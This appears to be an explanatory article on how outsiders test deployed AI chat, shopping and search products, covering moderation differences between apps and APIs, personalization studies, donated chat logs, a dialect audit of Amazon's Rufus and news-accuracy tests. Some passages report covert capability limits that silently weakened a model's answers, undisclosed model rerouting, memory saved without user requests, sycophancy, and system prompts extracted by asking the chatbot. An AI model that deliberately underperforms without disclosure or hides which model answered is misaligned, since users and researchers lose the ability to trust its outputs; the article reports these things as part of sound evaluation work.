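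The team also trained a smaller language model to classify individual responses as moderated or not. Across both products, it labelled 82% of app responses and 58% of API responses as moderated. ChatGPT's rate was higher in the app (86%, compared with 26% through the API), but Gemini's was higher through the API (89%, compared with 78% in the app). Gemini's result on this measure contradicts the paper's claim that apps are consistently more restrictive.

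### Agreement between the graders

The graders often disagreed. Lipphardt and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches due to chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

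For Gemini, the human graders and GPT-4o chose the same moderation label for 49 of the 100 pairs. Both used "equally moderated" more than half the time, so they would have agreed on about 38 pairs by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.49 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or 0.18. For ChatGPT, the human graders and Claude Haiku agreed on only 14 pairs, giving a kappa of 0.04. The graders also judged whether the two responses conveyed similar information. Across both questions and both products, kappa between the human and LLM graders ranged from 0.04 to 0.30.

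Much of the disagreement was about what counts as moderation. Among the pairs on which graders differed most, 54% involved an answer that gave real information along with cautions, and 43% one that addressed the question indirectly. One grader may see a warning about religious sensitivities as filtering and another as useful context, and a low kappa doesn't show which of them is right.

The human labels are also an imperfect standard. Only four of the 100 statements remained unresolved, but the two graders discussed them as they worked, so this is weak evidence of how often they would have agreed separately. The labels also named the API and the app, so the graders presumably knew which one had produced each response.

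### An added instruction and missing controls

Lipphardt and colleagues added the same instruction to every statement: "You are an expert at responding to statements. Respond to this statement:". Through the API, it was the system prompt. In the app, the researcher had to paste it into the message, where it ranked below the vendor's hidden instructions. The comparison between the app and the API therefore also changed the instruction's position, and a model may give the same sentence more weight as a system prompt than as part of a message. A second set of API requests with the instruction in the user's message would have shown how much its position mattered.

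The statements also range from a history question about Tiananmen Square to a request for help with killing a country's leader. Only the second should be moderated, but the study's score treats moderation of both the same way, so it can't show how often the filters block harmless statements or miss harmful ones. The paper acknowledges that a control set of harmless statements would have helped, but still concludes that vendors run a two-tier system in which developers get less-filtered information than the public. That is a plausible reading of the ChatGPT results, but the evidence for Gemini is too mixed to support it.

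In an earlier case, the API was more restrictive than the chatbot. In 2024 the investigative news site Proof News asked Claude whether climate change is a hoax. Through the API, Claude declined to take a view and said there were "reasonable arguments on multiple sides", while the chatbot firmly rejected the claim that it is a hoax. The API also declined to say whether a journalist should accept a bribe to bury a story, while the chatbot advised against it. Anthropic updated the API model while the reporter was working on the article, and the new version also advised against the bribe. One reporter asked only a few questions, and the API and the chatbot may have been running different versions of the model, but the results are a reason to test both before assuming that an API has fewer restrictions.

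### Rerouting to another model

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its classifiers sent flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the less capable Opus 4.8, and the product notified the customer. The company said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure combines harmful and harmless requests and counts whole sessions, so it doesn't measure either of the two error rates.

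According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic deliberately weakened Fable 5's answers to requests about developing frontier AI models and did not tell users when it did so. The company disclosed this in a 319-page document and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic. If that means 0.03% of requests, a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 26% chance of including at least one affected request. A tester who sent one would have seen only a somewhat poor answer.

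Researchers and developers protested, and the day after the launch Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a company statement that visible safeguards take time to make robust because people can probe them. The company said it could target hidden safeguards more narrowly and ship them quickly with very few false positives. Outsiders could not have checked that claim, because they could not see which answers the safeguard had weakened.

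The same flagged request can now produce different results in the app and through the API. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that the Claude apps by default rerun most blocked requests on an Opus model, show a notice and label the answer. Through the API, the developer gets a refusal unless they have set up a fallback model. To a tester who counts refusals, the API would appear much stricter, even though the classifiers flagged the request in both places.

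After a switch, the app stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation, so a tester needs a new chat for every question. The classifiers also scan files, search results and memory, so text that the tester never typed can trigger a block. On the API, after a conversation falls back, its later requests may go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Testers should therefore record the model name on every response.

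OpenAI began rerouting conversations for a different reason, to give people in distress better answers. In September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) said that ChatGPT would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the customer had chosen. By October, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), these conversations went to GPT-5 Instant if the customer was using the automatic setting or a model without reasoning. ChatGPT named the new model only when asked. Identifying an undisclosed model from its answers alone takes separate tests.

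OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, written for GPT-5.3-Codex, says that OpenAI also rerouted suspicious cybersecurity requests in Codex, its coding agent, to the less capable GPT-5.2. At the time, only an early test version of the command-line program showed a notice when this happened. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* states that the API's safeguards differ from those in Codex, and that a flagged API request can return an error instead.

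A tester's earlier prompts can affect later results. OpenAI may temporarily cut off an entire organisation's API access to its cybersecurity models after repeated suspicious requests. Since May 2026, ChatGPT has also been able to carry "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of serious risk, from one conversation to another. A new test account has no such notes, so ChatGPT may respond less cautiously to it than to a customer who has talked about self-harm before. An account that has sent dozens of prompts about self-harm may get more cautious responses than a typical customer would. A tester can check whether earlier prompts are affecting results by mixing harmful and harmless prompts in random order and comparing refusal rates early and late in the sequence.

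## Real users asking from their own accounts

In a field evaluation, real users ask the product questions from their own accounts, with whatever memories and settings those contain, and send the answers to the researchers. The conditions are less controlled than in tests run with memory switched off, but the researchers see what customers receive.

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users ask questions from their own accounts. They recruited these users in the United States in April and May 2025 through Prolific, a website that connects researchers with paid participants. The sample had equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men.

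Each participant logged in, turned personalization on, pasted each of 13 prompts into a new chat, and copied the answers into a survey. Nine prompts asked for five recommendations each, on subjects such as films, haircuts, restaurants and credit cards. Two were MMLU exam questions, and two came from ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday moral judgments. The team limited the survey to 13 prompts because people in a pilot dropped out of longer ones.

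For comparison, the team sent the same prompts repeatedly to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash through the API, with no history and a temperature of 1. It also built three kinds of sock puppet by adding text to the API requests:

- **Chat history:** a randomly chosen conversation from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, came before the question.
- **Retrieved history:** software searched 478,000 WildChat conversations for the 100 closest in meaning to the question, and one of these came before it.
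- **Written profile:** the request described an invented user, such as a village mayor who wants better public health services, and added five sentences such as "I have eight grandchildren."

The written profile is closest in form to ChatGPT's memory at the time, which was mainly a list of short facts about the user. None of the sock puppets used the product's own memory. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) comes closer, using invented personas to audit what commercial AI agents store.

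### Measuring variety

Wang, Ho and Koyejo compared the variety of recommendations in 100 answers from each group. With five recommendations per answer, each group made 500 choices. One measure counts the different options among them, from 5 to 500. Another takes the five most popular options and averages the share of answers that include each. The last is Shannon entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Here *p* is an option's share of the 500 choices. If all 100 answers name the same five companies, each company has a share of 0.2 and *H* is ln 5, or 1.61. If ten of the answers switch to another five companies, the original companies have shares of 0.18 each, the new ones have 0.02 each, and *H* rises to 1.93. *H* is ln 10, or 2.30, if the answers split evenly between the two sets. It reaches its maximum of ln 500, or 6.21, when no option appears twice.

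Users got more varied answers from their own accounts than the API gave, on all three measures, for all nine recommendation questions and both products. When asked for companies the user might like, the API named Tesla in 93% of answers and Patagonia in 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in users' own accounts. Among the sock puppets, those with written profiles tended to get the most varied answers, even more varied than those from real accounts.

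The MMLU answers also varied more. On one question, users received all four answer choices between them. This variation is worse than it is for films or haircuts, because only one choice is correct. But the team used only four questions, picked because the API's answers to them already varied, so the results don't show how often answers would differ between users on a typical exam.

### Possible causes of the variety

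Wang, Ho and Koyejo attribute the extra variety to personalization. However, each user asked each question only once, so the results combine differences between accounts, chance variation between runs, and differences between the app and the API. The repeated API calls measure chance variation only for the API. To separate the three, the team would have needed to repeat questions on the same accounts and also ask them on empty accounts in the app.

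Answers to the dating app question suggest that the chat app itself affected the recommendations. *Personalization in Practice*, an undated manuscript by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues that uses the same field data, reports that GPT-4o mini never recommended an app aimed at queer users through the API. ChatGPT recommended one to 14 of 77 queer users (18%), which the researchers read as a sign of minimal personalization. But ChatGPT recommended Grindr, an app used mainly by queer men, to 60 people. At most 14 of them were among the queer users, so at least 46 were among the other 323 users (about 14%). Most of the increase from the API's zero therefore had little to do with the user's sexual orientation. Gemini recommended such apps 39% of the time through the API, but only 8 of 72 queer users (11%) received one through their own accounts.

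Answers also vary with the user's location. Users said the recommended restaurants were local in 90 of 153 ChatGPT answers and 269 of 331 Gemini answers, not counting answers that named only chain restaurants. An app can estimate a user's location from the network connection, without memory of earlier chats.

Saved memories can explain only part of the variety, because 162 of the 400 ChatGPT users had none. Comparing the answers they received with those the other 238 received would partly test memory's effect, although people with saved memories probably also use ChatGPT more. The model also doesn't always use the information in an account. ChatGPT told 97 of the 251 people who had put their name in its custom instructions that it did not know their name.

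The survey may also have made accounts more personalized than usual. It told everyone to turn on memory and invited them to fill in custom instructions before asking the questions. Only 800 of the 1,606 people who started the survey finished it, and some who dropped out were reluctant to create an account or log in to one.

The team checked the pasted answers against 50 links to shared ChatGPT conversations. Fifteen links did not work and three led to a different question. Of the other 32, 27 confirmed the answer, four contained earlier conversation despite the instructions, and one had incorrect content. The paper describes this as high fidelity among the links the team could verify, but the 27 confirmed answers are only 54% of the whole sample. Copying errors are still unlikely to explain a fall from 93% to 35%.

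The app and the API may also have served different versions of the model. ChatGPT users opened a link that requested GPT-4o mini. *Personalization Double Binds*, a later draft of the manuscript, describes this as enforcing the model, but the link does not confirm that the versions matched.

### Simulated users and leaderboard rankings

Real users could not run a full benchmark at reasonable cost, so Wang, Ho and Koyejo put 514 MMLU questions to a model on behalf of ten simulated users with chat histories and ten with written profiles. Scores varied more between simulated users than between repeated API runs. They compared this variation with the gaps on HELM Lite, a public leaderboard where the top two models were 0.6 percentage points apart and the first and fifth were 3.7 points apart. They concluded that personalization could completely reorder the models.

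That can happen for individual users, but a leaderboard would normally average over many. If ten users' scores span 3.7 points, their standard deviation is probably about 1.2, and the standard error of their average is about 0.4. Personalization also changes the order only if it affects some models more than others. The top two models were hard to separate in any case. If they differed on 6% of the 514 questions, the standard error of the gap between their scores would be √(0.06 / 514), or 1.1 points, which is nearly twice the gap.

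Stronger evidence comes from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored lower with every simulated user than in any ordinary API run. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this. But the added text may have distracted the model, and a real product might select or shorten a user's history differently.

The paper also reports that, on 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini with chat histories gave at least one response that was absent from ten ordinary runs. This figure needs a baseline, because a second batch of ordinary runs would also contain some new responses. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 10% of the time, that answer has a 23% chance of appearing in a second batch of ten runs but not in the first.

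### Later evidence on personalization

In their manuscripts, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues examine who received which recommendations, but they do not test newer models. After correcting for multiple tests, they found no significant difference by race or gender for most questions. Both chatbots recommended different haircuts to men and women, and Gemini also recommended different credit cards and neighbourhoods.

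These results cast doubt on sock puppets built from a few identity details. When the researchers added "Keep in mind that I am Black" to a request, GPT-4o mini always recommended the film *Black Panther*. In the field study, the film appeared in answers to one of 400 ChatGPT users, half of whom were Black. Simulated profiles can therefore produce as much variety as real accounts without reproducing the variety that real users see.

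Wang, Beeghly and colleagues also conclude that chatbots usually personalize more than users want. They measure personalization as the share of recommendations outside the five most popular, and compare that share with the share of people who said they wanted a personalized answer. A chatbot that picked films at random for everyone would score high on this measure without using any personal information, so the comparison does not establish that users receive too much personalization.

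The Tesla figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect today, because products now have more personal information to use. According to ITIF's *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (2026), OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory in 2025 to cover past conversations, and in 2026 Google connected Gemini to services such as Gmail, Photos and YouTube.

Tests of newer systems suggest that personal information can make answers worse. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* tested 13 models with user profiles and retrieved memories. Performance fell by an average of 61.7% on the paper's measure of sycophancy and 45.9% on its measure of irrelevant personalization.

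*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked 87 people to compare pairs of answers to their own questions, one written with their own memories and one without. Across about 1,000 judgments, users did not consistently prefer the answers that used memory. Automatic evaluators chose those answers much more often, so a study that relied on an LLM judge could overestimate the benefit of memory. The paired design isolates the effect of memory better than the 800-user study, but it measures preference rather than correctness.

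### Three forms of live-use testing

Researchers can also collect conversations people have already had, or run trials in which people use AI for their own tasks. Votes on arena sites come from real users too, but not from their everyday accounts.

| Method | Realism | Control | Privacy | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted prompts from real accounts | Real accounts, but the researcher's questions | Same wording for everyone; account contents vary | Answers can reveal personal details | Others can reuse the prompts, but not the same accounts |
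| Donated chat logs | Real questions and whole conversations | None over prompts, models or settings | Logs can expose years of private life, including other people's | Others can recheck the analysis only with access to the logs |
| Trials with people's own tasks | Real work and its results | Random assignment, if people follow it | Researchers may see private work | People cannot do the same task twice as if it were new |

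### Donated chat logs

European data protection law (the GDPR) gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) used this right to collect 138,231 conversations from 300 people, containing 825,672 exchanges between December 2022 and January 2026. Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so the sample leaves out occasional users. They received $5 for their conversations and could earn more for a survey and other files.

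The logs record how users respond to ChatGPT's suggestions, which scripted prompts would miss. Users followed a direction ChatGPT had proposed in 18.3% of exchanges and ignored its suggestion in another 24.6%. The share of conversations in which the user followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50% over the period.

Part of that rise could come from longer conversations. If users follow a suggestion in 18.3% of exchanges, independently each time, they will do so at least once in 45% of three-exchange conversations. The model, the interface and people's habits also changed over the three years, and the researchers controlled none of them.

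Logs can also show how a hidden component behaves. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT's memory in logs from 80 of these participants. They located the records ChatGPT creates when it updates its memory and traced each one to the message that prompted it. They found 2,050 memory entries, of which 28% contained personal data. For 96% of all entries, they found no request from the user to save anything.

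The 96% may be somewhat too high. The researchers identified requests by looking for words such as "remember", "store" and "save", which could miss requests phrased differently. The words they list are English, but 48 of the 80 participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain.

Donated logs often lack information about the product. ChatGPT's export records the model used, but *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* could not identify the model for nine of 19 participants. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 donated transcripts from Replika and Character.AI and kept 145 after removing role-play and very short chats. Those transcripts did not record how users or the companies had configured the characters.

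People who donate logs also differ from those who don't. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the 237 Character.AI users who donated chats tended to have used chatbots for longer and to disclose more about themselves, and were more often single. People with higher well-being were less likely to donate. The researchers adjusted for these differences with a statistical model, which can correct only for what they measured.

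Payment affects what people are willing to share. In the 800-user study, 21% of ChatGPT users with saved memories shared them without extra payment, and 44% shared them for $0.40. Some memories contained health histories and details about illegal drug use, friends and children.

Protecting users' personal information makes the results harder to check. Karnam and colleagues do not share their logs with third parties and plan to delete them within three years of the project's end. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues released the lists of recommendations but not the full answers, which often included personal details. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a larger project with 202,590 donated conversations from 1,252 people, used software to replace names and places with generic labels. This removes obvious identifiers, but a distinctive story can still reveal who wrote it.

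### Trials in which people do their own tasks

Logs do not show what would have happened without the product. METR (2026), an independent AI evaluation group, measured this in a trial with 57 experienced software developers, who submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI, and the developers recorded how long it took. For the tasks with AI, they could use tools such as Claude Code and Codex, so the trial measured the effect of access to AI rather than of one product.

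In METR's earlier trial, which used tools from early 2025, AI made tasks take 19% longer (95% interval 2% to 39%). In the new trial, which began in August 2025, ten returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less (interval 15% less to 9% more). Both of the new trial's intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on the time either group took.

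METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because of which tasks and developers were missing. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Others refused to take part. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 25% of the time overall, but a developer who submits only the tasks on which it makes no difference will show no saving.

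Random assignment cannot correct this, because the developers chose the tasks beforehand. Some also left tasks unfinished when METR assigned them to be done without AI, and others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their hours hard to record. METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger than its estimates. It is considering shorter, better-paid trials and fixed tasks, which would be easier to control but less like developers' ordinary work.

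A vendor can run a more precise trial by changing one component of its own product. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 adults in the Google Health App a trial of three chatbots: one with minimal instructions and two designed to help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. People who used the preparation chatbots were more likely to report feeling ready for their visit. Outsiders cannot assign a vendor's customers to different hidden instructions, but they can build their own chatbot on an API. *Tailored to you* (2026) does this, giving one group's chatbot a summary of past conversations and another's a survey profile. The results of such a study apply to the chatbot the researchers built rather than to a commercial product.

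## Shopping assistants and AI search engines tested from the outside

Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, answers questions in the Amazon app and on its website, but outsiders have no API for sending it prompts. AI search engines pose a similar problem because their answers depend on which web pages they find that day, and calling the model directly skips the search. Testers therefore have to use the products themselves. They also have to write their own answer keys, since no benchmark includes the washing instructions for a jacket on Amazon or the answer to a question about this morning's news.

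### The same shopping questions in six dialects

In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tested whether Rufus works equally well for customers who write in different dialects of English. Earlier researchers had compared how models respond to tweets in African American English and to "translations" of them into Standard American English. In one collection of such pairs, the crowdworkers who wrote the translations had often removed swear words along with the dialect, and more than 10% of the original tweets contained more swear words than their translations. A model that reacted to the swearing would therefore appear to react to the dialect.

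To avoid this, the team started with 30 questions that Amazon had published as suggestions for Rufus or as examples of what shoppers ask. Most were general, such as "Compare OLED and QLED TVs." Six were about a particular product, such as whether a jacket is machine washable. For these, the team picked a product at random from the first page of search results.

A program called Multi-VALUE rewrote each question in African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English, using grammatical rules from an atlas compiled by 84 linguists. The team then made each text progressively less formal by removing the capital letters, then removing the punctuation, and finally adding typos. Thirty questions in six dialects and four levels of formality gave 720 prompts. The researchers entered them by hand in the phone app from a new Amazon account and cleared the chat history after each one.

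They graded the answers by hand, marking an answer "unsure" if Rufus asked for clarification or said it lacked the information, and "incorrect" if it contained a factual error. In one incorrect answer, Rufus took a typo for OLED literally and described the vintage look of "Olde TVs". For product questions, a correct answer had to point to relevant text on the product's page.

Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the standard versions. It also gave significantly more unsure answers to the Indian and Singaporean English prompts. When every prompt had typos, the only significant difference the team reports is in incorrect answers to Singaporean English, although they conclude that typos make the problem worse. The comparison with typos has only 30 prompts per dialect, so it could miss smaller differences.

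The clearest result came from questions that left out the verb "to be", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do ("This jacket machine washable?"). Rufus ignored 25 of 36 such questions (69%) and searched for other products instead. When the verb was included, it answered incorrectly 6 times out of 108 (6%).

The missing verb could explain much of the gap for those two dialects. At the 6% rate, about two of the 36 prompts would have produced errors anyway. If all 36 were in African American or Singaporean English, the other 23 errors would add nearly ten percentage points to the error rate on the 240 prompts in those dialects.

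The 36 prompts provide less evidence than 36 unrelated questions would, because they were probably nine sentences, each written at four levels of formality. Some also differed from the standard version by more than the missing verb. One published example, "this here jacket machine washable?", adds "here" as well as dropping "is". Asking the six product questions in standard English with and without the verb would isolate its effect and take only 12 messages.

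The rewriting program also limits the conclusions. Many of its Chicano English prompts were identical to the originals because the atlas lists few features for that dialect, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that Rufus serves Chicano English speakers equally well. Native speakers had checked the program's output for four of the dialects but not for the fifth, Singaporean English, where Rufus did badly on both measures. Harvey and colleagues also caution that their results show bias against text written in a dialect, not necessarily against the people who speak it. The paper includes no response from Amazon.

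### A replica of Rufus

Entering hundreds of prompts by hand is slow, so the team also built a replica of Rufus that a script could query. They gave GPT-4o mini a system prompt from GitHub that someone claimed to have extracted from Rufus, then sent the replica 1,620 prompts through the API.

A replica needs the same model, system prompt and outside tools or filters as the product. The researchers could not be sure they had any of these for Rufus, because Amazon built it on its own custom model and they could not verify the prompt. The replica also had no access to Amazon's products and no way to check, for example, whether a particular jacket was washable, so they scored it only on unsureness.

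The replica was also more often unsure when the prompt was in a dialect other than Standard American English. On prompts that both systems received, it agreed with Rufus more than 90% of the time on whether an answer was unsure. Agreement above 90% could arise by chance if unsure answers were rare. If each system were independently unsure 5% of the time, they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of prompts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would have been more informative.

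The similar pattern suggests that language models other than Amazon's also have trouble with these dialects. But the replica had no product search, so it could not reproduce the missing-verb error, in which Rufus searched for other products. A tester who relied only on the replica would have missed this error, which was the most specific fault in the audit and the easiest for Amazon to fix.

Khanmigo, the tutoring chatbot of the education charity Khan Academy, would be easier to copy. Khan Academy has named the underlying OpenAI model, and in October 2024 Harvey and colleagues obtained a realistic-looking system prompt by asking the chatbot for it. But Khanmigo uses a calculator, so a replica without one would make arithmetic mistakes that the real product avoids. Even the right model and a circulated prompt may not be enough, as the Stanford audit found when it tried to reproduce chat apps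 through the API. The team therefore recommends checking any replica against a small sample of the real product's answers.

A replica is more useful for exploring possible causes. A researcher can change only its system prompt and see whether the fault disappears. The result is a hypothesis about the product, which the researcher could test in the app with a few well-chosen questions.

### Finding the source of a quoted passage

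Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center, a journalism research centre, tested ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, its paid version Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, and xAI's Grok 2 and Grok 3 for *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025.

The researchers chose 20 news publishers and randomly selected ten articles from each. They copied a passage from every article and asked each product for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. With 200 passages and eight products, this made 1,600 queries. They graded the article, publisher and address by hand.

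| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Correct | All three were right |
| Correct but incomplete | Some were right and the rest were missing |
| Partially incorrect | Some were right and some were wrong |
| Completely incorrect | All three were wrong or missing |
| Not provided | The product gave no information |
| Crawler blocked | The publisher had barred the program that collects pages for the product |

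The products answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly overall, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Plagiarism Today's *AI Search Fails at Citation* (2025) explains that the overall figure combines partially and completely incorrect answers, so an answer that named the right article but gave a broken link counted as an error. Grok 3 gave 154 links to error pages in 200 answers, sometimes after identifying the article correctly.

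An error rate also depends on how the tester treats unanswered questions. Copilot was the only product that declined more queries than it answered. A breakdown by TechSpot, apparently of Copilot's results, lists 96 answers, of which 66 were completely incorrect. That is 69% of the answers but 33% of the 200 queries. ChatGPT never declined, but it misidentified 134 articles and expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free versions but also more wrong ones, mainly because they declined less often.

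Answers to a question about a passage's source are easy to grade. The researchers already knew where each passage came from, so they didn't have to judge whether a summary was fair or a fact was still current. Some answers were still hard to grade because news sites often republish each other's articles. Perplexity Pro cited republished copies for three of ten articles from the Texas Tribune, a news site that had a partnership with Perplexity.

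Few people paste a paragraph into an AI search engine and ask who wrote it. They are more likely to ask what happened, and the researchers acknowledge that the task may not reflect typical use. The test also doesn't measure how well a product summarises the news, which can differ from how well it finds sources.

They also chose only passages for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. This shows the task was feasible, but it rules out a fair comparison with Google, because Google would have passed every item by design.

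The small number of articles per publisher makes the findings about individual publishers less certain. ChatGPT identified only one of ten passages from the San Francisco Chronicle, although the newspaper's owner had a content deal with OpenAI. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate as high as 45%. Such cases show that a deal doesn't guarantee accurate citation, but they don't show whether deals help on average. The team asked each product about each passage only once and expected that a second attempt would often produce a different answer.

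Only OpenAI and Microsoft replied to the researchers, and neither addressed the specific findings. OpenAI wrote that it had worked with partners to improve citations and would keep improving its search results. Microsoft wrote that it respects publishers' instructions to crawlers. The scores are from February 2025, when Grok 3 was still in beta, and are now mainly of historical interest.

### Newer tests of news answers

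Public broadcasters have tested AI assistants on more ordinary questions by having journalists grade the answers. In December 2024, 45 BBC journalists assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered 100 questions about the news, and found significant problems in 51% of responses, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC extended the test to 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

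Sims reports in *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* that about 45% of the answers in the larger study contained errors. That figure covers more than false statements, because the journalists also assessed sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of opinion from fact. An accurate answer with a poor source could count against a product. Journalists are well qualified to judge these things, but they work for organisations that compete with AI products for readers, so having people outside those organisations grade a sample of the same answers would help.

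A more recent test avoided editorial judgement by using multiple-choice questions. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), by Mirac Suzgun and James Zou, describes 14 days of testing in February 2026. Each day, the researchers wrote 25 questions for each of six BBC regional services, based on that day's articles, and put them to six chatbots. In total, they asked 2,100 questions and collected 12,600 answers.

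The most accurate systems were Gemini 3 Flash (95.6% correct), Grok 4 (95.0%) and Gemini 3 Pro (93.7%). Across all six systems, 1,497 answers (12%) were wrong. This error rate can't be compared with the Tow Center's 60%, because choosing from a list is easier than supplying a web address. In a parallel test without answer choices, accuracy fell by 16 to 17%.

Average accuracy was 79.3% for questions from the BBC's Hindi service and between 88.9% and 91.3% for the other five services. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news site. Suzgun and Zou conclude that the systems read Hindi well but often failed to find the Hindi article and answered from an English source instead.

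This also exposes a weakness in the answer key, which treats the BBC article as correct. One article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. A chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave the share as 10–12%, answered 10%, and was marked wrong. The researchers attribute 32.7% of the errors, or about 490 answers, to chatbots using a different source in this way. If all of those answers were defensible, the error rate would be 8% instead of 12%. The key also disadvantages some vendors, because the BBC restricts access by AI companies. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while GPT-5 cited it in 0.2%.

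Suzgun and Zou also tested questions that contained a small false detail, as real users' questions often do. Four leading models had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions, but with a false detail, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 scored 19%. Models sometimes pointed out the false detail and still answered incorrectly. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out 80% of the false details but got only 55% of the questions right, while Grok 4 pointed out 59% and had the highest accuracy.

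Chatbots can do much better when the false claim is well known. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) found that they mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and handled them better than search engines did. AI summaries above search results did worse. The test used 30 questions, including why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One likely reason chatbots did better is that journalists have already debunked many such stories online, whereas nobody has written about a detail that a researcher has just invented.

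Two tests before the US midterm elections of November 2026 show how much the definition of an error matters. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* gives a 90% chance that a leading chatbot's answer to a question about the midterms would be flawed. Its definition of a flaw includes factual errors, a clear partisan lean and citations of foreign state-controlled media. A study by the consultancy Dewey Square Group found that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated, and that 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. These figures come from Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes an NPR report. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the NPR report.

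The two tests also used different questions, so their different definitions of an error explain only part of the gap. The 5.9% figure is probably the most useful of the three for someone about to vote.

### Full Fact's daily questions

Most of these tests put each question to a product once, but an AI search engine can give a different answer the next day. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, therefore asks the same questions every day. The first report on this daily testing, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, appeared in October 2026 and covers ten weeks and 22 questions. The questions range from simple facts to disputed civic subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's staff wrote a benchmark answer to each question and published these benchmarks with the report.

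Five models took part, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*. If each answered every question once a day, the project would have collected 22 × 70 × 5, or 7,700 answers. Fact checkers graded repeated responses by hand on five criteria:

- **Factuality:** the claims are accurate and reflect the evidence.
- **Transparency:** the answer cites good sources and makes its uncertainty clear.
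- **Timeliness:** the information is current.
- **Consistency:** the answer stays materially the same over time and when the question is worded differently.
- **Civic responsibility:** the answer is balanced and does not amplify misinformation.

Full Fact found that the chatbots answered many questions reliably, and that none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But they sometimes presented old policies or figures as current, and several gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Their sourcing varied in quality. Full Fact also found a handful of clear failures of consistency, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

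Repeating a test makes occasional errors much easier to find. If a chatbot gets a question wrong 10% of the time at random, a single test has a 90% chance of missing the problem. Seventy daily tests would find about seven wrong answers, and the chance of finding none is less than one in a thousand.

The timing of errors can also help explain them. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on ten of 70 days. If those days are scattered, chance or changing search results could explain the errors. If they are the first ten, something probably changed on day 11, such as the model, the search index or a web page the chatbot relies on. Daily questions alone can't show which of these changed, but repeating a question several times on the same day would show how much the answers vary by chance.

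Timeliness and consistency can also conflict. If the government changes a benefit rate in week five of a test, a chatbot that keeps giving the old rate is consistent but wrong. Graders therefore need a dated answer key, and should count a changed answer as inconsistent only if the correct answer stayed the same.

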